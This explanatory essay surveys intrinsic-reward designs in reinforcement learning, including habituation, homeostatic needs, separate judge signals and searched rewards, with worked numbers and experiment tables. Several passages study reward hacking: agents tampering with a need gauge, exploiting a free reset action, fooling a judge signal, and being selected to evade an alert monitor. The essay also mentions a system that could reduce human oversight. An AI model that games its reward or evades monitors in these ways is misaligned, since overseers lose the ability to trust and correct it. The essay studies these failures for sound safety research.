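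A bonus can also fade as the agent learns. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) studied rewards for information gain, the reduction in an agent's uncertainty about how its world works. They proved that these rewards shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain. They also warned that a bonus that persists can bias the agent away from the best policy for its task.

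Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The first flip has an expected information gain of 0.31 bits. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows it is fair, and further flips bring no gain even though the agent still can't predict them. If the coin lands heads ten times in a row, the expected gain from the next flip is about 0.005 bits. Real agents have to approximate this calculation, and a poor approximation could bring back the noisy television problem.

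Satiation works differently, because a need returns after the agent has met it. A returning need is essential for charging a battery but may be unhelpful for exploring. Metoyer compared a need to see new views with an ordinary novelty bonus that faded with repeated visits. Agents succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with the novelty bonus, in 11 with a need that grew slowly, and in none with a need that grew four times as fast. Metoyer concluded that satiation had helped agents in the main experiments mostly because it rewarded hand-picked steps, such as opening the door.

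### Habituation and comparison

People also get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they hope for. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these tendencies, which often make people miserable, could help an agent learn. They gave simulated agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward for the task, Q is the agent's current value estimate for the action it took, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The second term makes the agent habituate, because a reward counts for less once the agent expects it. The third term compares the reward with the aspiration level. The weights of the three terms are w₁, w₂ and w₃.

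Habituation helps an agent adjust faster when a place stops giving reward. Suppose an agent can stay in a spot that gives a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.9. An ordinary agent's estimate Q of the value of staying settles at 10. If the agent instead learns only from r − Q as its reward, the estimate settles at about 0.91. When the reward disappears, with a learning rate of 0.5, the ordinary estimate loses 5% at each step and takes 90 steps to fall below 0.1. The habituated estimate loses 55% at each step and takes three.

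Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps an agent explore. If the aspiration level is 0.95, every empty square yields −0.95, so places the agent has visited look worse than places it hasn't. The agent keeps moving until it finds food, which still yields +0.05.

Dubey and colleagues tested these agents in a small grid with food in one corner. They tried many weights and aspiration levels and kept the best version of each agent.

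| Average task reward over a lifetime | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each visit to the food sends the agent elsewhere | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Habituation made little difference until the food began to move, as the calculation above suggests. Comparison helped in every setting, but only with a suitable aspiration level. The best level for the agent with only comparison was 0.9 in the first setting and 0.05 in the second. If the level is −0.1, an agent gets a positive reward for standing on an empty square and will probably never find the food. If the level is too high, everywhere the agent goes looks bad and it learns a poor policy. Agents also stayed dissatisfied when their options were too similar,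 and their performance did not improve.

If f roughly measures happiness, as Dubey and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument, the agents that did best were often less happy, which would be concerning if they could feel. The researchers acknowledge that this measure ignores the distinction between wanting and liking. They took their ideas from the psychology of happiness and tested them with machine learning.

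When a reward fades in a reward-driven agent, the pull toward it weakens too, because the agent learns its values from that reward. The sensitized wanting seen in addiction doesn't fade with pleasure in this way. A designer who adds a separate signal for pull would therefore have to make that signal fade with the reward.

### Objectives with a target

A homeostatic objective sets a target and penalizes the agent for having too little or too much. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, a project with Joel Pyykkö, Pihlakas (2024) argues that AI safety tests have neglected such objectives. The paper presents small grid worlds, some for several agents, that test whether agents can handle these objectives. The hope is that an agent that can have enough of something will have less reason to take extreme actions to get more.

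This hope has some mathematical support. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of energy and can choose between a certain 10 units and a gamble that gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. An agent rewarded for each unit has no preference, because both options give 10 on average. An agent that loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target prefers the certain option, because the gamble always leaves it 10 units away.

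An agent with such an objective has to track how much it has already collected, since that determines whether more would help. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a method that includes this running total in the agent's state. The method can handle homeostatic objectives in tasks of limited length. For endless tasks, its guarantee covers only a variant of these objectives in which the penalty is proportional to the distance from the target and an unmet need grows over time.

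Limiting the reward removes an agent's incentive to abandon the task but doesn't ensure that the agent learns it, as Metoyer's agents with a free reset showed. Keramati and Gutkin drew on research into how the body regulates itself to give designers a useful formula for drives. But engineers have long built thermostats with set points, and the formula doesn't depend on any split between wanting and liking.

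### Pull that follows current need

The salt-deficient rats suggest a design in which a reward's pull depends on the agent's present condition. Suppose a robot has a stored value of 1 for going to its charging dock and 0.4 for cleaning a room. The designer multiplies the value of the dock by the need for charge, h, which is 0 when the battery is full and 1 when it is empty:

pull of the dock = h × 1

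When the need h is 0.8, the dock has a pull of 0.8 and the robot heads there. When the robot is halfway down the hall, a technician fits a fresh battery. The need drops to 0, so the pull does too, and on its next step the robot turns around and starts cleaning without having to learn anything.

A robot that relied only on a stored value of 1 would carry on to the dock. If docking with a full battery earns nothing and the learning rate is 0.1, the robot would make nine trips before the value fell below 0.4. A designer could avoid this by giving the robot its battery level as an input, but the robot would then have to learn from experience what to do at each level. Metoyer's agents received their needs as inputs, but nothing in their design made them adjust correctly to a condition they had never met.

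The weakness is that the robot's behavior now depends entirely on h. A gauge stuck at 0 would let the robot drain its battery while cleaning, and one stuck at 1 would keep it at the dock forever. If the robot can change the gauge, it may also have a reason to.

Suppose the robot's reward is the fall in h², as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, and the dock is three steps away. Charging fully will earn 0.64, which is worth about 0.47 now if γ is 0.9. If the robot instead sets the gauge to 0 directly, it earns the full 0.64 at once. With the gauge at 0, the dock no longer attracts the robot, even though its battery is still nearly empty.

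The designer could instead reward the robot for the charge that actually enters the battery and use h only to adjust the pull. Resetting the gauge would then bring no direct reward. But if the robot is also rewarded for cleaning, it could still learn to reset the gauge so that the need for charge doesn't interrupt its work. Penalizing the agent for each reset worked in Metoyer's grid, but a designer can only penalize tampering that the system detects.

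Neuroscience has more to offer here than in the earlier designs. Reward theory already allowed rewards and values to depend on the agent's state, but the salt experiments show that a learned aversion can become an attraction in a state the animal has never experienced. They also suggest that, for this to happen, the animal must predict the particular outcome and have a built-in link between that outcome and the need. An agent given only the multiplier could want something more or less, but it could not come to want what it used to avoid.

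### A separate judge of outcomes

An agent could also have a second signal that measures what an outcome was worth and weakens the agent's pull toward it when the outcome is disappointing. For a curious agent, this signal might be learning progress. Animals seem to have something similar. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* distinguishes reward, whose experienced value lets an animal adjust its goals to its current needs, from reinforcement, which only strengthens habits.

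Forbes and colleagues (2025) built a working example, although they designed it to preserve the best policy rather than to imitate brains. Their agent has one critic for game points and another for novelty. When the points critic rates an action as worse than the agent's usual behaviour, the program reduces the novelty bonus until the action no longer looks better overall.

Suppose the agent's usual behaviour in some state is expected to bring 5 points of game reward and 2 of novelty, 7 in total. Another action would bring only 4 points of game reward, but it has an immediate novelty bonus of 3 and leads to a state with 2 more points of novelty. Ignoring discounting, its total is 9, so the agent would choose it. The program cuts the bonus from 3 to just under 1, which brings the total to just under 7. The agent still gets some reward for novelty, but not enough to make it choose the action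 with less game reward.

Over 20 runs each, all three versions of this method scored higher on average in *Montezuma's Revenge* than agents with the ordinary novelty bonus. Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for the best version, in which the correction started at zero and grew during training.

The gradual start helps because the game critic's ratings are uninformative at first. Before the agent has scored any points, the critic may rate every action as 0. The rule then treats all actions as equally good for the game and raises the bonuses of the less novel ones so that none looks worse than average. This weakens the agent's incentive to explore when it most needs to explore.

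The main objection to a separate judge is that it is another proxy, so an agent that learns from its verdicts may find ways to get good verdicts without good outcomes. A capable judge doesn't remove the problem. *Motif* (2023) used feedback from an AI model to create an intrinsic reward for the game *NetHack*. Agents trained only on this reward played more like people and survived longer. But in one task, combining it with the game's own reward led to behaviour that no longer matched human intuition. Two reasonable signals can therefore produce a bad result when an agent optimizes their sum.

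One reply is to let the judge reduce the pull but never increase it. An agent that fooled such a judge would only keep the pull it already had. The method in the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments lacks this safeguard because it can also raise a bonus.

Separate signals for wanting and liking can be safer than a single signal, even if both are imperfect, as long as they fail in different situations. If each is wrong in 10% of situations and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1%. But a learning agent doesn't encounter situations at random. If that 1% offers the most reward, the agent will tend to find it and stay there. The errors are also unlikely to be independent if both signals come from the same sensors.

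A designer could also keep the judge out of training and use it only to alert a person when pull and outcome diverge. Training would then not reward the agent for deceiving the judge. Some pressure to evade the judge would remain, because designers who discard every agent that triggers an alert will eventually select one that fails without triggering one.

The shock-rod experiment raises a problem that these replies don't address. The rats had a working judge, since they flinched at every shock, but it couldn't stop them from going back while the laser was on. Suppose a judge has lowered an agent's learned value for a tile to −1, while a fault adds 2 to the tile's pull. The final pull is +1, so the agent keeps going there. To stop the agent, the judge would have to limit the final pull directly. In reward theory, agents generally act on what they have learned about outcomes, so designers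 who rely on it have little reason to look for this kind of failure.

### Searching for drives

All these designs require someone to choose numbers, such as how fast a need grows or how high an aspiration should be. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg proposed in 2010 that designers could search for them, much as evolution did. Their optimal-reward framework separates the designer's objective from the reward that the agent learns from. The designer trains agents on many candidate rewards, measures how well each agent does on the objective over its lifetime, and keeps the reward that produced the best result:

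r* = the candidate r with the highest average objective score for agents trained on r

When designers choose an agent's reward by how well it serves their objective, the best reward may not be the objective itself, because real agents have short lifetimes and explore imperfectly. Dubey and colleagues chose rewards this way, and their agents collected more food when they learned from comparisons than when they learned from the food reward alone. Singh and colleagues concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree.

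Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, applied the idea to needs like those in the earlier study. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or changing a door or box. Every need had a weight, an amount of relief and a growth rate, which made twelve numbers to choose. One search drew 120 candidates at random, and the other tried 120 using CMA-ES, which concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well. The searches and follow-up checks took 1,560 training runs on two tasks.

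Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each winning reward, on those tasks and on a third that the searches had not used. The learning score is the average success rate over training, so agents score higher if they learn sooner or reach a higher success rate.

| Reward | Key-and-door task | Second search task | Unseen task | Unseen task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
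| Found by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

On the unseen task, the CMA-ES reward beat the three alternatives Metoyer had named in advance: the random-search reward, novelty and the task reward alone. It did much worse than the hand-designed needs from the earlier study, but on this task those needs responded only to picking up a key and opening the locked door, so Metoyer had effectively told the agents which events mattered. The CMA-ES reward did better than the hand-designed needs on the second search task, where those needs responded to any object or door.

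The unseen task has several doors. The reward found by search gave the agent credit only for the first door or box it changed, which might not have been the important one. Metoyer suggests this as a reason for that reward's weaker result but hasn't tested it.

The more sophisticated search had no clear advantage over random search on the tasks used for searching. Its best candidate scored 0.692 during the search but 0.596 in new runs, while random search's best candidate went from 0.610 to 0.632. Metoyer suspects that only a few choices matter, such as giving pick-ups and doors a positive weight and not letting those needs grow back. About one random candidate in 16 would get four such choices right.

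The drives found by search were also less like hunger than one might expect. In the CMA-ES winner, only the need for new views grew back. The other three drives gave reward only once per episode, like the one-time bonuses in Metoyer's first study.

### An exploit the search never saw

Metoyer then retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward on the key-and-door task and gave half of them a free action that reset all their needs. Before the test, Metoyer calculated that a reset at the start of an episode would earn about 0.64, the most reward the needs can provide in an episode, and predicted that learning would collapse. With the reset action, the learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents in the main experiment that received only the task reward had scored 0.286, so the searched drives were probably worse than no drives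 when agents could reset their needs.

The agents with the reset collected an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, almost the maximum. As in the earlier study, they didn't press the reset obsessively. Late in training they pressed it in 7.9% of steps, about half as often as an agent choosing at random.

The search couldn't have protected against the reset, because no candidate ever faced it. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, along with a wider variety of tasks. Nobody has tested whether this would produce a drive that is both useful and resistant, or only one so weak that resetting it isn't worthwhile. Even a successful search would cover only the exploits someone had thought of. Brains have a similar weakness, since human drives evolved long before purified cocaine existed.

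Larger searches carry further risks. *Habitats* (2026) describes a system, with code released by Google DeepMind, that automatically generates and evolves agents' objectives as executable programs. Its developers warn that outside controlled simulations it could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation or reduce human oversight. They recommend restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment and a reliable way to stop the system.

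The optimal-reward framework was inspired by evolution and did not draw on research into wanting and liking, but that research reveals a gap in it. Metoyer's search varied only the reward, and every agent learned from its reward in the same way, so the search could not have found a separate mechanism for pull. A broader search could also vary how strongly needs affect choice and whether a judge can limit the pull. If the best agents had separate signals for wanting and liking, that would be evidence that the split is useful in its own right and not just an accident of how brains evolved.
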